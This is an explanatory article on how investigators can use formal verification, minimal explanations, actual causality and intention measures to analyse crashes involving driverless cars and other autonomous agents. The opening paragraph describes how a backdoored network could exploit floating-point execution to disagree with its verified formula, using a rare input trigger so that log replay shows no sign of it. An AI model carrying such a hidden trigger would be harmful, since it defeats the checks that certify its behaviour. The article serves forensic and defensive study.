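An investigator can check the log, which gives some protection that an engineer verifying a network before release lacks. The attacks by Szász and colleagues depend on the machine running the network, not on particular inputs, so if the car's computer triggered one, it would affect decisions throughout the log. Replaying the log would then reveal many decisions that disagree with a formula over real numbers. But an attacker might add a second condition, such as a rare combination of inputs, and then the log might contain no sign of the backdoor until the crash.

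Knowing exactly how the car's computer adds numbers also helps. Szász and colleagues prove that if the machine always adds in one known order, and the verifier calculates its ranges in the same order and precision, those ranges contain the machine's result. This is another reason to preserve the libraries, compiler options and hardware model. If the order varies from run to run, the verifier would need the orders that give the smallest and largest results, and the researchers suspect finding these is NP-hard in general. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, since its rounding errors have a known limit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same gap for certificates that rely on a limit on how fast a network's output can change.

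If a network wasn't built to deceive the verifier, the investigator can allow for rounding errors by leaving a margin. The earlier proof showed that the score is at least 0.05 when x1 is between 0.85 and 1. A few 32-bit operations on numbers below 1 cause errors of around a ten-millionth, so rounding can't reverse the decision. The claim that the car moves whenever x1 exceeds 0.8 is also true in exact arithmetic, but it has no margin and might fail on the car's computer for a distance just above 0.8. Errors can accumulate in a large network, so someone has to calculate how large the margin must be.

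Counterexamples near a threshold cause the opposite problem, because a violation in the formula may disappear on the real machine. The competition's organisers tightened their rules in 2026 for this reason. Earlier contests had tolerated small violations of the query's limits, so a proof and a counterexample could in principle both count as correct. Now the input must lie exactly within the stated ranges, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. An investigator should run the counterexample on the same hardware and software the car uses, since a reference computer may round differently near the threshold.

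### Why camera images are harder

After a collision with a pedestrian, an investigator might ask whether the car would have braked if the person had been half a metre further left. If the formula has a variable for the pedestrian's position, the investigator can write this question in one line. But a camera network has only pixels as inputs, and no simple formula specifies which pixel values correspond to the person standing further left. Moving the person changes every pixel that shows them, along with the background they cover or uncover, the shadows and perhaps the reflections.

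Most image queries avoid this problem by letting each pixel vary independently within a small range, but this can't represent movement. In a row of four pixels where 1 is bright road and 0 is a dark figure, 1 1 0 1 shows someone at the third pixel, and 1 0 1 1 shows them one place to the left. Ranges that include both images must let the second and third pixels take any value from 0 to 1, so they also include 1 1 1 1, an empty road. The query "would the car always have braked?" will fail on the empty road, so the investigator will learn nothing about the pedestrian.

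Independent pixel ranges are still useful for questions about noise. If the network gives the same classification for every image whose pixel values are within 1/255 (the smallest step in an ordinary digital image) of the logged ones, slight sensor noise didn't decide the outcome. If the verifier finds an image within that range that the network classifies as a pedestrian, the network was close to detecting one.

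Some researchers have tried to express movement in pixels. The MetaRoom benchmark in Ladner and colleagues starts from a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room. Its designers calculate how each pixel changes as the camera moves or turns slightly, and use the lowest and highest values as that pixel's range. α,β-CROWN answered 99 of the 100 queries, but the movements were only roughly a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Half a metre is about 50,000 times as far, and the ranges would be too wide to be useful at that distance.

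A more promising approach puts an image generator in front of the first network. The generator is a second network, trained to draw the scene from a few meaningful numbers. The verifier treats the two networks as one, so the investigator can vary a distance instead of thousands of pixels. In one benchmark, the generator draws the view from an aircraft on a taxiway, using the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A controller then steers using the image. Nine tools answered all 60 queries. In another benchmark, a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and the tools check whether another network estimates this distance correctly. α,β-CROWN answered 20 of 21 queries.

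A proof of this kind covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce images of a person pushing a bicycle at night, the proof doesn't cover that case, however wide the range of positions. The investigator would need evidence that the generator can reproduce the scene of the crash, starting with the logged image.

Scale is also a problem. The competition's object detection benchmark runs a cut-down version of the YOLO detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 queries, with a time limit averaging five minutes per query. A high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 770 times as many pixels as those images, and a car may have several cameras and combine many frames.

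For now, an investigator can edit the logged image or reconstruct the scene in a simulator, move the pedestrian, and run the real network on the result. Such runs can't prove a would-query, but if the images are realistic, testing a few hundred positions would show whether the failure was confined to one spot. The formula can then leave out the image network and start from its output. If the network classified the pedestrian as a cyclist, the investigator can treat that label as an input and prove how the rest of the program would have responded to the correct label.

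## Finding which inputs were enough to fix the decision

A would-query tests a scenario the investigator has already thought of. But an agent may have dozens of inputs, and the investigator may not know which ones to vary. An algorithm can search for a small group of logged inputs that fixed the decision, meaning that no change to the other inputs could have altered it.

In the second crash at the junction (right signal, d = 12, v = 5), the signal and the distance were enough to guarantee that the car would move, assuming the distance can range from 0 to 50 metres and the speed from 1 to 7 metres per second. With a right signal, the car moves at any of these speeds if the distance is above 1.5 × 7 = 10.5 metres.

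### Two kinds of minimal set

A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their logged values guarantees the logged decision, whatever values the other inputs take within the stated range. A set is contrastive if changing its inputs can alter the decision while all the others keep their logged values. Either kind of set is minimal if removing any one input disqualifies it. Researchers call minimal sufficient sets abductive explanations and minimal contrastive sets contrastive explanations.

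If a stands for the logged inputs and f for the program, the definitions are:

```
S is sufficient:   for every x in the range that matches a on S,
                   f(x) = f(a)
C is contrastive:  for some x in the range that matches a outside C,
                   f(x) ≠ f(a)
```

The first is a would-query that holds S fixed, and the second is a might-query that loosens only C.

For this crash, distance and signal form the only minimal sufficient set. Neither is enough alone, because the car waits when the other car is 12 metres away and there is no signal, and also when the other car is 5 metres away and there is a right signal. Distance and signal are therefore each a contrastive set. Speed is not, because the car would have moved even at 7 metres per second.

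### One verifier call per input

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to find a minimal sufficient set. The algorithm starts with every input fixed at its logged value and frees them one at a time. After freeing each input, it uses the verifier to check whether the decision can now change. The input stays free unless the decision can change, in which case the algorithm fixes it at its logged value again.

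| Input released | Inputs still held | Can the car wait? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Distance, signal | No | Speed stays free |
| Distance | Signal | Yes, at d = 5, v = 5 | Hold distance |
| Signal | Distance | Yes, with no signal, v = 5 | Hold signal |

The algorithm needs only one pass over the inputs. When it fixed the distance again, it had found an example in which the car waits. Later steps can only free more inputs, so freeing the distance at the end would still allow that example and let the decision change.

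If the verifier times out, the algorithm has to keep the input in the set. The final set is still sufficient but may no longer be minimal. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies this algorithm to neural networks and measures the effect by substituting a verifier that only propagates bounds. The average set for images of handwritten digits grew from 181 pixels to 331. An investigator should therefore mark any input that is in the set only because of a timeout, since nobody has shown that it matters.

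### Why the two kinds of set always overlap

Every sufficient set shares at least one input with every contrastive set. If two such sets had no input in common, changing the values in the contrastive set could alter the decision while every input in the sufficient set kept its logged value, which would contradict the definition of sufficiency.

Conversely, any set that contains at least one input from every contrastive set is sufficient. If it were not, the decision could change while the inputs in the set were held fixed, so the inputs outside it would form a contrastive set that shares no input with it. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives the full duality from earlier results on contradictory formulas, showing that the minimal sets of each kind are the minimal ways to choose at least one input from every set of the other kind. In the crash, the minimal contrastive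 sets are {signal} and {distance}, so the only minimal sufficient set is {signal, distance}.

This gives investigators another way to find sufficient sets. Networks are often sensitive to small changes, so small contrastive sets can be easy to find, and a standard optimisation program can then use them to find the smallest sufficient set. Investigators can also use the duality to identify inputs they can ignore. As *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, an input belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set. Speed belongs to neither kind of set here, so stopping the car never requires changing the speed.

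### The explanation depends on the range

Suppose the speed can go up to 20 metres per second. From 8 metres per second upwards, the controller requires at least 12 metres even with a right signal, so speed alone can stop the car. All three inputs are then necessary. If we instead keep the original speeds but assume that the other car is never closer than 11 metres, the signal alone is enough.

| Distance (metres) | Speed (metres per second) | Minimal sufficient set |
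|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 1 to 7 | Distance, signal |
| 0 to 50 | 1 to 20 | Distance, signal, speed |
| 11 to 50 | 1 to 7 | Signal |

The code, the log and the decision are the same in all three rows. An owner who wanted to blame the other driver's signal could propose the third range, so the investigator has to justify the limits, for example with measurements of traffic at the junction.

*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) adds a test that accepts only realistic combinations of inputs, and both definitions then ignore the rest. Suppose speeds can reach 20, but the test accepts a car signalling right within 15 metres of the junction only if its speed is 7 or less. Distance and signal are then sufficient again. However, the test also rejects the case of a driver who has left the indicator on and is going straight ahead at full speed, which may be the danger the investigator needs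 to consider.

For images, nobody can write such a test by hand, so researchers usually train a second model to detect unusual inputs. Adding this detector can make a minimal sufficient set much harder to find. For a decision tree, finding one takes only polynomial time, but Amir and colleagues prove that the task can become NP-hard when a more complex detector is used to identify realistic inputs.

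*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) proposes making a set more informative by replacing its logged values with ranges. For example, with a right signal and speeds up to 7, the car moves at any distance above 10.5 metres. This tells an investigator more about the decision than a guarantee that covers only a distance of exactly 12 metres.

### Results on images

VeriX treats each pixel as an input and lets the free pixels vary by up to a fixed amount. For handwritten digits, with variations of up to 5 per cent, Wu and colleagues found sets that averaged 181 of the image's 784 pixels and took an average of 175 seconds to compute. The sets include dark background as well as the strokes of the digit, because white pixels in the background could turn a 2 into another number. For an image of a zero, the set shrank as the permitted variation narrowed. At 1 per cent it was empty, because no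 change that small could alter the classification.

They also tried the method on a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway. The sets of inputs that were enough to fix its estimate covered the lines on the ground and sometimes a patch of bare tarmac where a line could have been.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced a faster version, VeriX+. It tries to free a whole batch of pixels with one query and splits the batch only if that fails. It also chooses a better order, starting with the pixels whose variation is least likely to threaten the classification. These are the averages for three convolutional networks, the usual kind for images:

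| Images | Pixels, VeriX | Pixels, VeriX+ | Seconds, VeriX | Seconds, VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 106 | 101 | 439 | 42 |
| Traffic signs | 569 | 356 | 1,898 | 251 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 665 | 554 | 1,617 | 371 |

The size of a set can suggest whether the network made an error. On one digit network, the sets averaged 177 pixels for correct classifications and 399 for wrong ones. A classifier that combined set size with the network's confidence detected errors with 82 per cent accuracy for digits and 73 per cent for traffic signs, on samples chosen so that half the classifications were wrong. An unusually large set at the critical moment might therefore justify a closer look at the network's input, but it doesn't prove that the network misread that input.

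*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of the CEGAR loop. Its algorithm merges similar units to make a smaller network whose output range always encloses the original's output. Any set of inputs that is enough to fix the small network's decision is therefore enough to fix the original's. When a counterexample holds for the small network but not the original, the algorithm restores some of the merged units. The method cut computing time by 41 per cent for digits, 36 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 56 per cent for traffic signs, though explaining the decision on one traffic sign still took nearly three hours on average.

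*FAME* (2026) reports smaller sets of sufficient inputs and shorter times than VeriX+. It also reports the first sets of their kind for a ResNet (a common type of deep image network) on CIFAR-10, where exact methods become intractable. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that takes seconds on deep networks, but its explanations remain large and complex. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers networks that process each input separately and add up the results. The number of verifier calls grows only logarithmically for these networks, but verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, according to the paper.

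### Explaining several steps at once

An agent's harmful action may follow a series of decisions. Bassan and colleagues extended both definitions to such sequences in their 2023 paper. A sufficient set can then include inputs from any step, and holding them fixed must guarantee every action in the sequence. The formula must also specify how one state can lead to the next, and this constraint can make the set smaller. In their toy system, one input never changes between steps, so holding it fixed at the first step is enough to guarantee both actions.

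Researchers trained networks to steer an agent across a grid, using eight inputs per step, and explained 931 sequences of up to 14 steps, or 112 inputs. Treating a whole sequence as one large network took an average of 304 seconds and gave a minimal set of 33 inputs on average. Working forwards one step at a time took about a second and gave an average of 18. Each method solved at least 98 per cent of the cases, so their averages cover almost the same sequences.

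The smallest sets averaged only 7 inputs. The researchers found them in 39 seconds by collecting contrastive sets and tracing each one back through the earlier steps. So a set of 33 inputs can be minimal, meaning that no input can be removed from it, and still be several times larger than necessary. Tests with a simulated wheeled robot gave similar results.

### How hard it is to find the smallest set

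The deletion algorithm never has to compare different sets, but an investigator looking for the smallest set might have to consider every possible set and, for each, every possible value of the remaining inputs. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that finding the smallest set is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for ReLU networks when the free inputs can vary within a region. The problem would therefore probably remain hard even with a tool that solved every NP problem instantly. The paper also proves that approximating the smallest set is intractable.

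*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reaches similar conclusions about finding changes that would, or would not, alter a decision, and discusses what this means for regulators. A rule that required the smallest explanation could demand something nobody can compute, so it is more realistic to require a minimal one.

Simpler learned components are easier to explain. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) points to polynomial-time algorithms for models written out as complete tables. These algorithms would suit the small value tables of Judson and colleagues' cars. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to compute every minimal contrastive set for a decision tree in polynomial time.

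### Does a sufficient set explain the decision?

Suppose the log had shown a distance of 30 metres instead of 12, with the distance limited to 11 to 50 metres and the speed to 1 to 7. Either the right signal or the distance alone would guarantee that the car moved. The distance would be enough because the controller never requires more than 21 metres without a signal. The deletion algorithm would return whichever of the two inputs it tried to release last, so two experts could each correctly prove that a different input fixed the decision.

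Neither proof would show that the input caused the decision in the ordinary sense that the car would have waited without it. Without the signal, the car would still have moved at 30 metres. The only minimal contrastive set contains both inputs, so an investigator who computed both kinds of set would see that both inputs had to change for the car to wait. Deciding which of the two was an actual cause requires a further test.

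In *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems*, Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey (2026) apply a similar idea to machines such as wind turbines. They look for a minimal set of assumptions whose removal resolves a mismatch between expected and actual behaviour, and they call the result causal. But they note that several minimal sets may exist and that their algorithm uses a heuristic to pick one. "Causal" therefore seems too strong, since another ordering could have produced a different result.

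A contrastive set has a weakness of its own, because it shows only that some change to its inputs would alter the decision. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, add the new values and the inputs that must stay as logged for the new decision to be guaranteed. Applied to the second crash, with the original ranges, this gives:

| Change | Must stay as logged for the car to wait |
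|---|---|
| Distance to 1 metre | Nothing |
| Distance to 5 metres | Speed |
| No signal | Distance and speed |

The claim that the car would have waited without the signal is true, but it is the most fragile of the three. The researchers find the right-hand column by looking for a set of inputs that is enough to fix the counterexample's own decision. In their experiments on tree ensembles and neural networks, the method generally needed no more changes than popular tools that return a single counterexample.

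They also give an exact form to Lewis's idea of the nearest possible worlds, following earlier work that measures the distance between worlds by counting the inputs that differ. This avoids having to compare a change in metres with a change in a signal, but it is crude, because moving the other car by one metre counts the same as moving it by forty.

Large sets are a more practical problem, because a judge could make sense of "distance and signal" but not of a list of 181 pixels. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports a common criticism that absolute guarantees over a whole range lead to excessively large or uninformative sets. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) studies one remedy, which is to require only that the decision stays the same in a given proportion of cases. If speeds ran from 1 to 8.5, a strict set would need all three inputs, because the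 car waits at speeds of 8 or more. But if every speed were equally likely, distance and signal alone would fix the decision in 93 per cent of cases. The investigator would then have to defend the assumed probabilities as well as the range.

Another remedy would be to group pixels so that the pedestrian or the road surface counts as one input. The deletion algorithm works unchanged on groups. It is uncertain whether people find any of these sets helpful, and Wu and colleagues leave that question to future work.

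### Comparison with feature-attribution scores

The more familiar way to explain a learned model is to give each input a score. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around the logged input and uses the simple model's coefficients as scores. SHAP uses Shapley values, which were devised to divide a group's winnings among its members. It reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

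To calculate Shapley values for the second crash, we assume that half of all cars signal right and that every distance from 0 to 50 and every speed from 1 to 7 is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the car moves in 82 per cent of cases. Setting all three inputs to their logged values raises this to 100 per cent, and the Shapley values divide the 18-point difference among the inputs.

| Input | Shapley value (percentage points) | In the minimal sufficient set? |
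|---|---|---|
| Signal | +24.1 | Yes |
| Distance | +0.1 | Yes |
| Speed | −6.2 | No |

The distance has a score near zero, although changing it alone could have stopped the car. Twelve metres is short, so on its own it makes moving less likely than average, but together with a right signal it makes moving certain. These two effects almost cancel out in the score. The scores correctly measure average effects, but an investigator who used them to decide which inputs mattered would discard the distance and keep the speed.

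Anchors, a related tool, uses sampling to select a set of inputs that it estimates to be nearly sufficient. In their 2025 experiments, Bassan and colleagues found that only 25 per cent of its sets were sufficient for digits, 17 per cent for traffic signs and 3 per cent for CIFAR-10. In their test, the other inputs could take any value within a small region, which is stricter than the near-sufficiency that Anchors aims for.

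But scores have advantages. In Wu and colleagues' VeriX experiments, LIME took 9 seconds per digit, compared with 175 for VeriX. Sampling methods also only need to run the model, so they work on networks that are too large to verify or whose weights are unavailable. And scores can distinguish strong influences from weak ones, which membership in a sufficient set does not.

*TrinityAI* (Jha and Lincoln) describes another method that needs only to run the program. It finds two sets of input values that lead to different decisions, then repeatedly halves the number of inputs on which they differ until only one is left, which must therefore affect the decision. In a route planner with 2,500 inputs, the method found the relevant ones (at most four) in under three minutes. If the decision depends on only a few inputs, the method gives a probabilistic guarantee that it has found them all.

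An investigator with a verifier can use scores and proofs together. VeriX ranks the pixels by a simple sensitivity score and releases the least sensitive first. For digits, this gave sets of 181 pixels, compared with 294 with a random order. If the score is misleading, the set may be larger than necessary, but the proof is still valid.

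## Following the decision over time: causes and evidence of intent

Most of the queries so far test what the agent would decide at a single moment. Suppose a driverless car on an icy road brakes hard just before it hits a pedestrian. An investigator might prove that the car would have braked at that moment whatever its speed. To judge whether it drove carefully, the investigator also needs to know whether it could have braked earlier, whether that would have saved the pedestrian, and whether its earlier choices had been leading towards a collision. The answers depend on how the car slides on the ice and how the pedestrian moves, so the investigator needs an environment model, a description of how the world responds to the agent's actions.

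### A model of how the world responds

The usual environment model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, each a full description of the situation, and a set of actions. A function P(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities don't depend on earlier states, so the current state must include anything from the past that still matters. The agent is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, chance alone determines what happens next, so one can calculate the probability of a collision from any state.

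Suppose the pedestrian on the icy road has fallen and can't get up. The car has three chances to brake before it reaches them, and each attempt has a 1/2 probability of stopping the car. We can find the lowest possible probability of a collision by working backwards from the last chance. With one chance left, it is 1/2, because the best the car can do is brake. With two chances left it is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and with three it is 1/8. A car that never brakes always hits the pedestrian. The last column shows a car that brakes only at its last chance.

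| Chances left | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Car that brakes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Programs called probabilistic model checkers do the same calculation for MDPs with many thousands of states.

The second column shows when the harm became unavoidable. Strictly, that was only after the car's last chance to brake, but by that chance even a perfect driver would have hit the pedestrian half the time. Each earlier failure to brake had made the collision harder to avoid. At the last chance, the car's probability of a collision equals the lowest possible, so an investigator who examined only that decision would find no fault with it.

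### When "but for" gives the wrong answer

Lawyers often test for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the act. This test fails when something else was about to cause the same harm. Imagine that two driverless cars, A and B, pull out in front of a cyclist. Car A hits the cyclist, and car B would have done so a second later if A had waited. The injury would have happened even if A had not pulled out, so by this test, A did not cause it. The result is the same for B, which did not hit the cyclist, so the test identifies neither car as a cause.

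The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the standard account of such cases in 2005. They describe a situation with equations that calculate each variable from others:

```
A hits  =  A moves
B hits  =  B moves and not (A hits)
injury  =  A hits or B hits
```

In a later version of the definition, by Halpern, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

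1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, if we may hold some other variables at their actual values while making the change.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The second condition solves the cyclist case. Car B did not hit the cyclist, so we may hold "B hits" at false. If A then waits, neither car hits the cyclist, so A's move was a cause of the injury. If B waits instead, A still hits the cyclist, whichever variables we hold at their actual values, so B's move was not a cause.

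This result depends on which variables the equations contain. If the investigator wrote only "injury = A moves or B moves", the two cars would be interchangeable, and only the two moves together would be a cause. The 2005 definition would count each move as a cause, because it also lets the investigator set other variables to values they did not have, under certain conditions.

The same reasoning applies inside a program. With the other car 30 metres away, the right-turn signal and the distance were each enough to make the junction controller move, but only the 1.5-second branch ran. If the equations have a variable for each branch, we can hold "the 3-second branch moves the car" at false and remove the signal. The car then waits, so the signal was an actual cause. The distance was not, since at 5 metres per second any distance in the assumed range of 11 to 50 metres passes the 1.5-second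 test. A defence lawyer could fairly object that without the signal the program would have run the other branch and moved anyway. Halpern and Pearl's account gives a definite answer only after someone decides which variables to include.

### Causes in a recorded sequence of inputs

A driving program responds to inputs continuously, so the cause of its behaviour may be a pattern spread over many time steps. A common approach is to mark the events in the trace that formed part of a cause. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (2024) objects that such marks do not show whether each event was enough alone or whether the events mattered only together. Suppose a controller moves off once it has read a right signal twice in a row, and the log contains three readings, all of them right. Marking all three would hide the rule that two consecutive right readings are enough.

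Coenen and colleagues therefore proposed temporal causality, in which the cause is a property of the whole sequence, such as "right twice in a row". *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) notes that the definition has three conditions modelled on Halpern and Pearl's, and describes a shorter characterisation by Finkbeiner and colleagues. In this version, we rank every possible input sequence by how far it departs from the log. The cause corresponds to the largest set that meets two requirements. Every sequence in the set must produce the effect, and for each sequence in the set, every sequence closer to the log must also be in it. For example, three readings that are each "right" or "none" give eight sequences. The controller moves in three of them: the logged one, right-right-none and none-right-right. The last two differ from the log in one reading each, so no other sequence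 lies between them and the log. The set therefore contains all three, which are exactly the sequences with two right signals in a row.

Causality checking, a related technique from Florian Leitner-Fischer and Stefan Leue, uses a model checker to explore a system's possible runs and, during that search, looks for combinations and orders of events that lead to a failure. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (2024) covers systems where exact timing matters. Its method represents all alternative delays of an event at once, so an investigator could test whether any earlier braking command would have met a deadline.

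*Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Coenen et al., 2023) looks for causes only among the inputs, which do not depend on one another, so an analyst can change them directly. This works for explaining why a program did something, but less well for explaining a crash, because a driver who saw the car brake might have reacted differently from what the log shows. Changing the agent's action then changes its later inputs, so the investigator has to go back to an environment model.

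### Causes when chance plays a part

If the environment is random, changing a cause may only make the harm less likely. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses Luke Fenton-Glynn's probabilistic version of Halpern and Pearl's definition. Roughly, the harm must be more likely to happen through the cause than without it, in every alternative that matches the real case on a chosen set of other facts. In the paper's small example, a car tries to drive out of a valley. Failure through one particular state has a probability of 0.345, compared with 0.15 for failure by any other route, so reaching that state counts as a cause.

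Rafieioskouei and colleagues write this condition as an SMT problem in which the cause is the unknown to solve for. To save time, they first merge similar states, then split them again if the solver finds no cause, much like the CEGAR loop. They tested the method on neural network controllers for the valley car and a lunar lander, and on a conventional autopilot for an F-16 fighter. On the largest F-16 model, with 13,842 states, merging cut the time from 9,582 seconds to 396.

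In one F-16 run, the aircraft had to climb from 1,000 to 1,400 feet. The solver identified a state at 1,293 feet from which failure was certain, because the autopilot's correction would break the limit on g-force. From a similar state at 1,241 feet, the probability of failure was only 0.19. Comparing the two states helps locate the point of no return, but it does not show which control input would have avoided it. Rafieioskouei and colleagues leave for future work models in which the agent can choose among actions. They also added the noise themselves, with randomly drawn probabilities, so the experiments provide evidence of the method's speed but little about real turbulence.

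Even a correct MDP may not determine what would have happened in a particular incident if the agent had acted differently. Suppose pedestrians at a crossing step into the road half the time, whether or not an approaching car sounds its horn. In the log, the car was silent and a pedestrian stepped out. The horn may affect nobody, in which case this pedestrian would have stepped out anyway. Or it may reverse everyone's choice, stopping those who would have stepped out and startling the others into the road. The MDP has the same probabilities in both cases, but the horn would have saved this pedestrian only in the second.

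Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, therefore calculate upper and lower bounds that hold for every causal model compatible with the data and with two assumptions. One assumption, counterfactual stability, is that a different action can change the outcome only if it makes some other outcome relatively more likely. The horn does not do this, so under this assumption the pedestrian would have stepped out anyway. Without the assumption, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The assumption is reasonable, but the answer here depends entirely on it, and the log cannot confirm it.

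With these bounds, Lally and colleagues search for the fewest changes to the agent's actions that would have led to an acceptable result on average, even in the worst case the bounds allow. In one simulated run, an agent crossing a grid walked into a fire. Changing one action would usually have kept it out of the fire but would never have got it to its goal. With two changes, it would have reached the goal more than 60 per cent of the time. The number of mistakes an investigator finds therefore depends on the outcome they compare against. A popular alternative method that assumes a single causal model often returned too few changes.

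Lally and colleagues call these changes an analogue of actual causes, because finding an actual cause would require knowing how the random events in the incident turned out. The shortest list of changes may include an unusual manoeuvre that no reasonable driver would have thought of.

### Sharing responsibility between agents

When several agents contribute to a harm, the investigator may also have to divide responsibility among them. Chockler and Halpern's 2004 measure gives an action a responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the harm depends on that action. If both cars had hit the cyclist at the same instant and either impact alone would have caused the injury, each car's responsibility would be 1/2.

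In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Triantafyllou and Singla study agents that share an environment but each see only part of it, like two cars at a junction. They argue that an agent's share of responsibility should reflect how many actual causes it takes part in, and that a good method should also consider whether an agent can manipulate its share. In their simulation, the choice of definition changed how much responsibility each agent received. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses a tree search to find the causes before dividing responsibility.

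### Agency and the intention quotient

Finding the cause of a collision does not establish what the agent was trying to achieve. Some older AI programs store their intentions explicitly in code that an investigator can read, but value tables and neural networks do not. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) therefore use "intention" narrowly, to mean the states of the world that an agent plans towards. They measure how close the agent's policy comes to the best policy for bringing about an event, such as a collision.

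For each state, a model checker calculates three probabilities of the event. P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest that any policy in a comparison set can achieve from there, and P_agent is the agent's own. The two measures are:

```
agency             =  P_max - P_min
intention quotient =  (P_agent - P_min) / (P_max - P_min)
```

Suppose the lowest probability is 0.1, the highest is 0.8 and the agent's is 0.7. Its agency is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so its choices mattered a lot. Its quotient is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86, so it acted almost as if it were trying to cause the event. Now suppose the lowest is 0.10, and the highest and the agent's own are both 0.12. The quotient is 1, the maximum, but the agency is only 0.02. The quotient is very weak evidence of intent here because the agent could hardly have changed the outcome.

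Over a whole trace, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the agency and also average the quotients, weighting each quotient by its agency. For the car that brakes late on the ice, the quotients at its three chances are 0.43, 0.33 and 0, which gives a weighted average of 0.29. The average agency is 0.71.

The investigator also sets thresholds. In their case study, the researchers draw no conclusion if the agency is below 0.5. Otherwise, they count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of 0.25 or less as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. The late-braking car's quotient falls between these two values. Cano Córdoba's thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, calls the thresholds reasonable but arbitrary. It suggests choosing them to match the legal standard of proof, which is higher in a criminal trial than in most civil cases, and ideally having everyone involved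 agree on them beforehand.

The comparison set also affects the result. If it included policies that make the car crawl along an empty street, the lowest probability of a collision would fall and the quotients of ordinary drivers would rise. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore exclude policies that stop the car when there is no pedestrian within 15 metres.

### A pedestrian behind a truck

In the case study, a car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. The car can brake, accelerate or coast, and the pedestrian moves at random but tends to use the crosswalk and avoid the car. The MDP has about 120,000 states.

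Along the recorded trace, the car's quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18. On that road, even the best driver would have hit the pedestrian almost as often as the worst, so the researchers needed more evidence. They propose three ways to generate counterfactual scenarios:

- An expert asks questions, such as what would have happened if the car had driven more slowly, and someone translates them into traces.
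- The expert chooses which variables to change and by how much, and a program samples the combinations.
- A program selects traces whose states are all within a set distance of the real ones. This needs the least expertise, but such distances can be expensive to compute and hard to explain.

The case study uses the second method, keeping the movements of the car and the pedestrian but varying the position and strength of the slippery patch, the pedestrian's caution and the presence of the truck. Each altered trace must still be possible and must still end in a collision. The program adds five scenarios at a time, stopping when the averages over all the traces cross the thresholds or when it reaches a limit. After 20 scenarios had been added to the original trace, the quotient was 0.84 and the agency 0.50, which the researchers count as evidence of intentional behaviour. The calculation took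 about five minutes.

They then compared three cars. The thesis explains how each one was meant to behave:

| Design of the car | Traces examined | Intention quotient | Agency | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

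The measure ranked the cars correctly, but the test was easy. According to the thesis, the first car and the recorded trace were made by hand to illustrate the method, so the study does not show how well the method would work on a trained policy. The rule for adding scenarios is also risky, because an investigator who stops as soon as the numbers cross a threshold may be reacting to a lucky batch. It would be better to fix the number of scenarios in advance.

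Anyone who repeats the study should check how the code defines a collision. The condition printed in both the paper and the thesis is true if the car and the pedestrian are within five metres of each other along the road *or* across it. The researchers probably meant "and", because under the printed condition a pedestrian on the road 50 metres ahead could count as hit.

Most of the agency in the final result came from the imagined scenarios, so the finding is about how the car tends to behave. A court could accept it and still conclude that the car's policy made little difference to this pedestrian's injury.

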